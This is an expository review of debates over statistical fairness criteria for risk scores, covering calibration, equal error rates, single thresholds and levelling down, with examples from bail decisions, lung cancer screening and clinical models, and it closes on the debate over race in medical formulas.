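The line between belief and action is less clear when people use scores to make decisions for themselves. In another example from Loi and Heitz, Ann and Bob each watch a film if a website gives them more than a 50% chance of enjoying it. Ann's scores are calibrated and Bob's are not, so Bob will usually choose worse. Equal error rates wouldn't protect him. Suppose a good film is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and the website wrongly recommends the same number of films to both. If the films wrongly recommended to Bob each had a 10% chance of pleasing him, and Ann's each had a 40% chance of pleasing her, he loses 0.8 per film on average and she loses 0.2. A patient who uses a risk score to decide about treatment is in much the same position as Bob, which makes Hellman's criticism less convincing in medicine than in court.

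### The appearance of a double standard

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives should be the same in each group, even if the error rates themselves differ. A group with a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate would match one with rates of 20% and 40%.

The argument starts from how much harm each kind of mistake does. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. If juries convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, everyone would recognise discrimination. Hellman argues that this double standard can also be described as a different balance between the two kinds of error for each group. In the COMPAS data,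 the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but only half the false negative rate for white defendants. These ratios make it look as if the court considers wrongful detention less serious than wrongful release when the defendant is Black, and more serious when the defendant is white.

Another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, would instead weigh all the costs and benefits to a minority, including the benefit to people who would otherwise be victims of crime. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so detaining more Black defendants might protect other Black people. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many skilled men low grades. Unskilled men who never took the exam may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but this doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. The reply is persuasive about fairness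 between the people scored. It also means that a rule could be unfair in Hellman's sense but leave the group better off overall, so an unequal ratio is not evidence that the group was harmed.

### The spread of risk

The main objection is that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how decision makers treat its members. Suppose 500 more healthy people from group A, all with scores near zero, come to the hospital for a check-up. The doctors treat none of them, and A's false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody's treatment has changed. Error rates can also differ when base rates are equal. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups are sick. In the first group, half the patients score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In the second, half score 0.6 and half score 0.4. If the scores are calibrated and doctors treat everyone above 0.5, the false positive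 and false negative rates are both 20% in the first group and 40% in the second.

Hellman concedes that a different balance of errors doesn't prove that anyone applied a double standard. For example, if police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court should release far more of them than of suspects arrested on strong evidence.

Hardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing two hypothetical scores. One uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language a person speaks at home. The other uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay. Only the first looks like profiling, yet the two can have exactly the same statistical relationship to group and outcome. Both violate equalised odds, and no test that looks only at scores, groups and outcomes can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate,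 not as proof of unfairness.

Hellman replies that unequal errors show how much is at stake for real people, which creates a duty to ask why the groups' risks differ. The recorded outcomes may be biased, as arrest records can be. Even accurate data can carry an earlier injustice forward. If Black children attended worse schools and left early, a score that counts their limited schooling against them makes past mistreatment a reason to treat them worse now. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and also gives the example of a parole board that holds a prisoner who was abused as a child longer because victims of child abuse reoffend more often. These are good reasons to question a score, but they depend on the history behind the data, and a gap in error rates is only a clue to that history.

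Equal error rates also guarantee less to individuals than the defenders' opening example suggests. The philosopher Sune Holm based the criterion on John Broome's theory of fairness. Castro and Loi object, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, that Broome's principle concerns each person's own chances, whereas error rates are group averages. After the hospital's adjustment, 61% of sick patients in each group get treatment, but a sick patient in B is certain to get it with a high score and has only an 8% chance with a low one. Small, Sokol and colleagues likewise find, in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, that adjusting decisions for group equality can conflict with treating similar individuals alike.

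Defenders also disagree about the remedy. Hardt and colleagues' procedure sets different thresholds for different groups, and Hellman argues that American law forbids courts from setting thresholds by race. Hellman would rather make the errors less harmful, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of jail, and make the predictions more accurate. To improve accuracy, an algorithm could use race to decide which other facts to consider. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones.

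## The case for calibrated scores and one threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues see better prediction as most of what makes a risk score fair, while defenders of equal error rates count it as one remedy among several. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, they recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex where that improves the estimate, and then treating people with the same risk in the same way. The resulting scores are usually calibrated, but they regard that as incidental. They favor this approach because it holds everyone to the same standard.

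### Why one threshold does the most good

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) consider a judge who must decide whom to detain before trial. They calculate net benefit much as in the hospital example. Each detention adds the person's risk of committing a violent crime if released, minus c, the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25. Each person adds to the total separately, so the judge maximizes net benefit by detaining everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else. Race doesn't enter the calculation, so the threshold is the same for every race.

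A judge who uses different risk thresholds for different groups could prevent more violent crime by using a single threshold, without detaining more people. Suppose the judge detains white defendants whose risk of committing a violent crime is above 20% and Black defendants whose risk is above 30%. Some white defendants with a risk of 22% are then in jail while some Black defendants with a risk of 28% are free. If the judge released 100 of those white defendants and detained 100 of those Black defendants instead, the jail would be just as full and there would be about six fewer violent crimes.

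If the law requires equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, the judge's best option is to set a separate threshold for each race, and these thresholds would be the same only by coincidence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this is also true when the law allows a small gap in false positive rates.

### The cost of equal rates in bail decisions

To estimate the harm such laws would do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's records for 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They predicted arrests for violent crime within two years, using a new model without race that ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS. They then looked for the safest way to detain 30% of defendants under each of three rules.

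| Rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Low-risk detainees are people whom a judge using a single threshold would release. The last column compares violent crime by released defendants with what it would be under that single threshold.

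A single threshold also has a drawback, because the judge would detain 40% of Black defendants but only 18% of white defendants. Among people who would not commit a violent crime, the judge would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Requiring equal detention rates would bring both races to 30%, so fewer Black defendants and more white defendants would go to jail. Black defendants would therefore gain from that rule on average, but the study shows that it would reduce public safety. This would leave Black people as a whole worse off only if enough of the extra crime fell on them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is likely, because most victims of violent crime know their attacker, but they did not estimate the number of victims by race.

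The same data cast doubt on the argument that requiring equal error rates would push companies to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues checked how often a model gives a higher score to a random reoffender than to a random non-reoffender. It did so 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from worse predictions. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by pooling high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. This lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants, but by the time it matched the white rate, the model ranked the reoffender higher only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A company that had to equalise only false positive rates could therefore comply by discarding information, and which Black defendants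 still went to jail would be largely a matter of chance.

### Lung cancer screening

The case for a single threshold is stronger in medicine, where the patient who bears the burdens of a test also gets its benefits. One well-chosen threshold then gives each group the most net benefit that its scores allow. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer screening. A CT scan can find a tumour early, but it takes time and money, and a false alarm can lead to an invasive biopsy. The researchers applied a standard risk score, with a recommended threshold of 2%, to participants in a US screening trial. They then calculated how the threshold would have to change to equalise either screening rates or false negative rates.

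| | Qualify at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |

Equal screening rates would mean scanning 62% of every group. About 12 in every 100 Black patients would lose a worthwhile scan. About 27 in every 100 Asian patients and 26 in every 100 Hispanic patients would get a scan that, on average, does them more harm than good. Setting every group's false negative rate at about 15% would move the thresholds in the same directions. Either rule would make it harder for Black patients to get a scan, even though Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer among American men.

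Coots and colleagues don't add up these losses, but the threshold suggests that they are small for each person. A threshold of 2% implies that finding a cancer is worth 50 times the cost of a scan. A Black patient with a 2.5% risk who isn't scanned would therefore lose a quarter of the cost of a scan (0.025 × 50 − 1 = 0.25). An Asian patient with a 1.3% risk who is scanned would lose about a third of that cost.

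Few people propose exactly these rules. Landy and colleagues, whose model Coots and colleagues criticise, want screening rates for minorities to be at least as high as the rate for White people, which would let Black patients keep the 2% threshold. Other researchers object to the current US guidelines, which recommend screening by age and smoking history and miss a larger share of cancers in Black people than in White people. With the risk score and a single threshold, Black patients have the lowest share of missed cancers. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different sets of people, but it suggests that the gap under the guidelines reflected a real fault, and that better estimates of risk can correct it without separate thresholds.

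### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a perfectly fair predictor can fail almost every statistical test of fairness. In his example, each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

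Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, half the people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
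| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of false positive to false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

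All ten measures differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Only calibration holds, because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equality on the ten measures, though a gap may be evidence that something is wrong.

Hedden's support for calibration is more cautious. Calibration is the only test the example doesn't rule out, and Hedden adds only a short argument that without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B had a 30% chance. A predictor would then have to use the room to be calibrated, and Hedden is inclined to allow this.

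In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the label describes one particular coin, while a risk score describes how other, similar people behaved. They compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record, and the other also uses the records of people of the same age and sex, so its customers pay partly for what strangers did. They think this is wrong unless something justifies it, and that the justification might include a fair distribution of errors between groups. Equalised odds could then be necessary for most real scores, though they don't claim to have shown that it is.

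Hedden's paper contains a partial answer. If defendants are sent to two rooms at random and scored with any calibrated score for reoffending, built from other people's records in the usual way, the error rates may again differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how anyone has been treated unfairly because of their room. The reply from Viganò and colleagues works better as a warning that race is not like a room, a point Hedden accepts.

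Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* against the common claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race, but women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A judge who knows only that the scores are calibrated by race can't infer what a 7 means for a Black woman. A designer can't solve the problem by checking every possible group, because one of those groups is the people the score is wrong about, so only perfect predictions would pass. Hu finds the same difficulty in other group statistics, including error rates.

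This is a serious problem for anyone who treats calibration by race as a guarantee to individuals. It weakens the case for a single threshold less, because that case depends on accurate estimates of risk. Using sex as well as race would make the estimate for a Black woman more accurate.

Other philosophers have looked for a compromise. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a requirement called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration. Every calibrated score meets it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

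### Calibration as a by-product of training

Designers often get calibration without trying. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) showed that ordinary training tends to calibrate scores for each group, as long as group membership can be inferred from the inputs. Training reduces prediction error, and poor calibration is an avoidable source of error. Suppose a model gives some patients in one group a score of 0.4 when half of them are sick. Raising their scores to 0.5 would cut their average squared error by 0.1² = 0.01. Training will tend to make that correction if the inputs distinguish these patients from people in other groups with the same score.

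Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how badly calibrated a score can be. For squared error,

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error)

The calibration gap is the average distance between people's scores and the actual rate among members of their group with the same score. The excess error is how much the model's error exceeds that of the best possible score based on the same inputs and the group. If the excess error is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. For any one group, the limit is 2 × √(excess error ÷ the group's share of the population). At the same excess error, the limit is 2.8 points for a group that makes up half the population and 6.3 points for one that makes up a tenth, so small minorities have the weakest guarantee.

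The guarantee also weakens when group membership matters and the inputs don't reveal it, as in the diabetes model described earlier, whose inputs were poor clues to race. In richer data, other inputs can supply the missing information. Liu and colleagues found roughly calibrated scores in the Broward County records and in an income dataset, even when the model did not use group membership.

When base rates differ, calibration conflicts with equal error rates, so better training usually moves scores away from equal error rates. A company can get calibrated scores without adding any fairness constraint, which makes calibration little evidence that anyone thought about fairness. Liu and colleagues advise being satisfied with calibration only where one is comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

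### Where the argument can fail

A decision maker can discriminate even with calibrated scores and a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, but the official detains only Black defendants. As with scoring by neighbourhood, the official discriminates by ignoring information.

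The recommendation to estimate risk as accurately as possible rules this out, but an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot detect it. The recommendation also does not specify how hard a designer must look for better data. A hospital that had never collected useful information about a minority could give every patient in that minority the same score and truthfully say that this was its best estimate. To protect such a group, the position must include a duty to collect information as well as to use it.

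Calibration may not always be necessary either. In Loi and Heitz's parole example, the judge's scores are not calibrated between men and women. They find no discrimination here because they count something as discrimination only if it makes a group worse off. Because the example relies on this narrow view of harm, it shows only that exceptions are possible.

The stakes may also differ between groups, in which case the reasoning that supported one threshold supports two. Suppose the right threshold for detention is 25%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that equal false positive rates in Broward County would then require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their 2018 text prints the two figures the other way round, but they explain that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) Those thresholds would be correct if detaining a Black defendant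 did about 24% more harm than a 25% threshold implies, and detaining a white defendant about 32% less. A court would need evidence to assume either these differences or equal harm.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this and list other exceptions. A bank may not have enough money for every qualified borrower, and different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A university may want a diverse class because all its students benefit. But they deny that the usual constraints are good tools for such aims. In the 2023 version of their paper, they show that these constraints typically lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning some other policy would be better by the standards of everyone involved.

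The case for a single threshold also depends on measuring the outcome correctly. If arrest records are biased, a score can predict arrests accurately and still give the wrong risk of crime, and checking the score against those records will not reveal the error.

Finally, judges and doctors don't always follow scores. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. This objection applies to the bail study, whose crime figures assume that a judge applies the thresholds exactly. A trial that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite provides some evidence from real use. Researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies in Virginia to adopt guidelines based on a risk score. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to go free, and the people released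 were on average less risky than those released elsewhere. But the trial compared agencies with and without the guidelines, so it doesn't show whether one threshold works better than two.

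## The case for a rule that no group may be made worse off

Some researchers start from the harm that a fairness rule can do, rather than from a standard for how decisions should treat people, such as equal error rates or a single threshold. They would forbid any rule that leaves a group worse off. At the imaginary hospital, doctors then could not equalise the false negative rates by withholding treatment from group A, which harms A, or by treating more low-risk patients in group B, which harms B.

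### Equality and priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the moral objection to levelling down. His *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes two ways of believing in equality. Telic egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself, whoever the people are and however it arose. Deontic egalitarians think that it is unjust, which implies that somebody has done wrong. The telic view implies that a disaster that made the better off as poor as everyone else would be good in one way, even though it helped nobody, and that blinding everyone who can see would be too. Many people find these implications absurd.

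Taking an eye from a sighted person to give to a blind one is different, because the blind person gains. Parfit imagines a world in which one of every pair of twins is born blind, and is inclined to think that doctors there would be justified in transplanting an eye from the sighted twin to the blind one.

Most telic egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can say that levelling down makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this misses the objection, which is that levelling down is not good in any way.

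Parfit's alternative is to give priority to the worse off. On this view, the worse off someone is, the more it matters to benefit them, regardless of how other people are doing. Suppose two groups of equal size don't know of each other, and either one has a well-being of 100 and the other 200, or both are at 140. An egalitarian can prefer the equal world because they think inequality is bad. Someone who gives priority to the worse off can prefer it too, because the 40 units the worse-off group gains can matter more than the 60 the other group loses. But only the egalitarian sees anything good in lowering the better-off group to 100.

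A deontic egalitarian can also avoid the objection by holding that the worse off are entitled to have their own position improved but not to have others made worse off. Many complaints about algorithms are deontic, since they accuse a court or a company of treating people unjustly. The objection applies only to the view that a smaller gap is better in itself.

*Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends that belief. Temkin argues that giving priority to the worse off is not a concern for equality, because vast gains for the richest people would still count as an improvement as long as nobody poorer was made worse off. The levelling down objection depends on an assumption Temkin calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone.

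Temkin offers two kinds of counterexample to the Slogan. In the first, a couple can have a child now, whose life would be hard but worth living, or wait and have a different child with an easier life. Waiting seems better, even though having the first child is worse for no one, since that child would otherwise not exist. In the second, wicked people live better lives than good people, which seems bad in one respect even if it is worse for no one. Philosophers still dispute whether a more careful version of the Slogan could avoid these counterexamples.

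If the Slogan is false, undeserved inequality can be bad simply because it is unfair. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind would therefore be better in one respect than a world where only half the people are. But he treats equality as only one ideal among several, so he can agree with Parfit that the hospital should not withhold treatment from A's patients, though they would disagree about whether withholding it would achieve anything.

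### How to close a gap at the lowest cost

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the usual fairness metrics commit designers to valuing equality and nothing else, generally without anyone having chosen that view. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default". It happens because the metrics record only the difference between groups. Let a and b be the false negative rates of groups A and B, with b the higher. The gap is

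G = b − a

If the hospital lowers b by an amount d, the new gap is (b − d) − a = G − d. If it raises a by d, the new gap is b − (a + d) = G − d. A training penalty of λ × G falls by λ × d either way, so the choice between helping B and harming A depends only on which results in less prediction error.

At the hospital, harming A results in a smaller loss than overtreating B. To lower B's false negative rate by one percentage point, doctors must find 3.5 more sick patients, which takes 17.5 more treatments and loses 5.25 units. To raise A's rate by one point, they withhold treatment from 6.25 high-risk patients and lose only about 1.9 units. If A had three times as many patients, overtreating B would result in the smaller loss. Which group is made worse off can therefore depend on their relative sizes.

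Mittelstadt and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of each group, whatever that share is, so designers pick the most accurate model that does this. Changing the decisions a model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate solution therefore tends to turn uncertain refusals into approvals in the worse-off group, and uncertain approvals into refusals in the better-off group. They saw this pattern when they ran standard example code from two popular fairness toolkits, but it isn't visible in reports that give only the size of the gap between groups.

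In Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example, a model that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designer first moves the Black patients with the least certain predictions from low risk to high risk, and stops when any further change would reduce accuracy too much. The designer can then close the remaining gap only by moving white patients from high risk to low risk, so that doctors miss more of their cancers and no Black patient gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to this last step. They add that levelling down can insult the people equality was meant to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure.

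They propose "minimum rate constraints" instead. For a rate that is good to have, such as the share of cases found, the designer sets a minimum m and requires

rate in group g ≥ m, for every group g

Lowering a group's rate never helps to satisfy this rule. On a dataset of American incomes, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the men's rate without changing the men's. However, levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than the standard method does. The minimum has to apply to each group separately. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule requiring the same share of every group to be above some minimum can still level down, because a designer can satisfy it by lowering the share in every group.

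But raising a group's rate can leave the group worse off. If the hospital had to find at least 60% of the sick patients in each group, doctors would treat about 50 more low-risk patients in B to find 10 more cases, and B's net benefit would fall from 75 units to 60. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that false alarms will increase and want hospitals to spend more on follow-up. This is reasonable for cancer screening, where a missed case is far worse than an extra scan, but the case for a minimum then depends on the same weighing of harms that sets a decision threshold.

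### Rules based on each group's losses

Other researchers state their rules in terms of each group's average loss, written R_g(h) for model h and group g. The loss can be the error rate or some other measure of how badly the model serves people. Minimax fairness looks for the model whose worst-served group does best:

choose h to minimise the largest R_g(h) across all groups g

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) trains models to make the highest group loss as low as possible. It does this by fitting an ordinary model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the groups with the highest losses. The paper reports datasets on which this works much better than equalising losses.

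Minimax allows a designer to harm a better-off group even when this helps no one. If B's error is 30% either way, minimax allows A's error to be 29% instead of 20%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) avoids this by considering only Pareto optimal models, those for which no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. But because minimax gives absolute priority to the worst-off group, it can still require large sacrifices for small gains. For example, it selects errors of 18% in A and 29% in B over errors of 10% and 30%.

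The choice of loss also matters. If the loss is overall error, the hospital already satisfies minimax with its single threshold, since it misclassifies 20% of patients in each group and can't do better with its present scores. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit, notes that when ordinary training already gives a minimax optimal solution, minimax methods find the same one. If the loss is the false negative rate alone, the best solution is to treat everybody, which would miss no cases but do B more harm than good. Diana and colleagues' method allows either loss and lets the designer trade it off against overall accuracy.

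A stricter rule forbids any group's loss from exceeding its loss under the unconstrained model h₀:

R_g(h) ≤ R_g(h₀), for every group g

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines egalitarianism with a rule that no group may be made worse off. It gives each group its own baseline and seeks equality only above it, which rules out leveling down the better-off group.

Suppose h₀ has the lowest average loss that any model of its type can reach with the available data. Under the rule, a replacement of the same type must do at least as well as h₀ for every group. If it did better for any group, its average loss would be lower than h₀'s, which is impossible. It must therefore have the same loss as h₀ in every group, which leaves the gap between groups unchanged. To narrow the gap without harming anyone, a designer needs something new, such as better data or a more flexible model.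 At the hospital, the rule would allow the further test that adds 30 units to B, but no adjustment that relies on the existing scores. In practice, the rule leads back to a single threshold and creates pressure to collect more information.

### Letting each group choose its model

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, borrowed an idea from economists who study how to divide goods without envy. They ask whether each group would collectively choose its own treatment over the alternatives, however large the gap between groups. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, developed this into a rule for fields such as medicine, where models may use attributes like sex and ethnicity. Each group z gets a model h_z, which must meet two conditions:

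R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀)

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′), for every other group z′

Here h₀ is a pooled model, trained on everyone without group attributes. Rationality means that a group's own model is at least as accurate for that group as the pooled one. Envy-freeness means that it is at least as accurate for them as any other group's model, so people wouldn't on average get better predictions by claiming to belong to another group.

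Ustun and colleagues illustrate the rule's advantage over parity with an example in which a sign of disease in group A is a sign of health in group B. Group A has slightly more people in the data, so a single model trained on both groups learns A's pattern and is wrong about 33% of A and 67% of B. Any change that lowers one group's error rate raises the other's, so a single model can equalise the rates only at 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Separate models would give both groups an error rate of 33%.

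Separate models need enough data from each group. Ustun and colleagues prove that their conditions will hold for new people, with high probability, once every group is large enough. The required size quadruples when a group's measured advantage from its own model halves. Their procedure therefore splits people by an attribute only where this seems to help, and discards splits that fail a test on fresh data. On five datasets, including ones on sleep apnoea, lung cancer and arrests, the main version of the procedure produced no statistically significant violations. In the income and lung cancer data, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew slightly. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the approach to data that do not record group membership. Its algorithm forms the groups itself.

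### When supplying group information makes predictions worse

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) tests whether adding age, sex or race to a medical model can only help, as designers often assume. It applies rationality and envy-freeness to clinical models. Using data on 1,152 patients, it compares a sleep apnoea model fitted without age and sex with one that includes them.

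| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The model made fewer errors on average, but more for young men and older women. These errors were measured on the data used to fit the models, though Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same effects on new data.

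One cause is that a simple model adds one correction for age and another for sex, and their sum may be wrong for some combinations of the two. In an invented example, 25 young men and 25 old women are all sick, while 24 young women and 27 old men are all healthy. A model without age and sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. The best simple model that uses age and sex makes 24 mistakes, but all of them are on young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

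Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on six clinical datasets. On four of them, with the most common kind of model, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate than necessary. They also examined a model that predicts death among patients with acute kidney injury. Using sex and race lowered the overall error rate but significantly raised the rate for Black men and for men who were neither Black nor white. The test set had only about 400 patients, so estimates for the smaller groups are rough.

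A problem with the recommendation to use race or sex wherever it improves the estimate is that predictions may improve on average but get worse for some of the people who supplied that information. The simplest fix is to give those people predictions from the model without group attributes. Using a separate model for each group sometimes works even better, but no technique prevented violations of the rule on every dataset. If a hospital must use one model for everybody, a violation may be unavoidable.

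### Scarcity, starting points and the choice of groups

Rules against harm work poorly when one group can gain only if another loses. Suppose the hospital has only 750 places for treatment, all taken by high-risk patients. To find one more case in B, doctors would have to give five places to low-risk patients in B, and taking those places from A would leave four sick patients there untreated. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that a fixed budget forces on a group from the avoidable losses that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise. A strict no-harm rule forbids both, so it would block even a transfer that did far more good than harm.

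The rule can also protect an unfair advantage. Suppose a lender has approved applicants in group A who have at least a 70% chance of repaying but has required 80% from applicants in group B. Holding everyone to 75% would turn away some applicants in group A, so a rule that uses current practice as its baseline would forbid the change. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down in such cases. Their example is American college sport, where most colleges could not afford to fund women's teams as generously as their most prestigious men's teams.

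A pooled baseline avoids relying on past practice, but it can set a low standard. In the example with opposite patterns, the pooled model misclassifies 67% of group B, and so does A's model. A model for B with a 60% error rate would satisfy both rationality and envy-freeness, although an error rate of 33% is possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their conditions as minimal requirements for this reason among others. They also assume that people want accurate predictions, which is usually true of patients but not of defendants, who may simply want a low score.

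The result also depends on which groups an auditor checks. In the sleep apnoea data, the error rate fell from 28.2% to 27.0% for women as a whole, from 14.8% to 14.2% for men, and in each of the three age bands. An auditor who checked sex and age separately would conclude that everyone had gained. Ustun and colleagues call this gerrymandering, and guard against it by applying their conditions to the smallest groups that the recorded attributes define. But smaller groups provide less data, which makes real harms harder to detect, and almost any change to a model will harm at least one group if the groups are small enough.

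### Levelling down on purpose

Egalitarians can also defend levelling down by its later effects, without claiming, as Temkin does, that equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which faced a lawsuit meant to stop it from marrying same-sex couples. The county responded by refusing marriage licences to everyone until the courts settled the question. No couple gained at the time, but many gay and lesbian people saw the decision as support for their cause.

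A developer could similarly make a model worse for the majority, so that a company could not profit from it until it also worked for the minority. The harm may fall on people who cannot improve the model, which is also a problem for Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal error rates push companies to collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that such reasons rarely justify levelling down in machine learning, because designers seldom identify the larger goal or check that the loss serves it. The tactic is also harder to defend in medicine than in Benton County, because couples there could marry once the dispute was over, while a patient whose cancer goes undetected may not be able to wait.

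## Should a medical formula use race? The arguments on each side

Since 2020, American doctors have argued over a fairness constraint that removes race from the formulas they use to diagnose disease and predict risk. Supporters of removing race say that formulas that include it steer care away from minority patients. Opponents say that removing it makes the estimates worse for those patients.

### The case for removal

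*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists 13 examples of tools that adjust for race, from cardiology to urology. Such adjustments can reduce Black patients' access to care whether they lower or raise the patients' estimated risk. One heart failure score adds three points for anyone who is not Black, so Black patients look less likely to die and may get less specialist care. A calculator for heart surgeons raises a low-risk patient's estimated chance of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black rather than white, which might persuade a surgeon not to operate.

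The developers of such tools usually examined past patients, found that race correlated with the outcome, and kept it as an input, often without explaining the correlation. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable for describing data but not for deciding how to treat a patient. They think that decision should depend on why the groups differ. Genetic differences might justify an adjustment, but they consider this explanation very unlikely in most cases, because people vary more within racial groups than between them. They think the differences more often reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. A formula that adjusts for race then treats the result of an injustice as a fixed fact about the patient, and can prolong the injustice if it leads doctors to offer less care.

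Racial categories are also crude. A doctor who uses an adjusted formula has to decide, with no help from guidelines, whether a patient with a white mother and a Black father counts as Black. Vyas told ACP Hospitalist (2021) that medical school had taught students that race is a social construct with no genetic basis, but that hospital tools then used it as an input. Critics fear that doctors who use these tools every day will come to think of race as biological.

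Medical societies have since objected to how clinical algorithms use race. In a policy statement for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Wright and colleagues (2022) write that race "has no place as a biologic proxy" and ask for tools that take account of racism itself. The American Medical Association has called for an end to the misuse of race in clinical algorithms (Medical Xpress, 2024).

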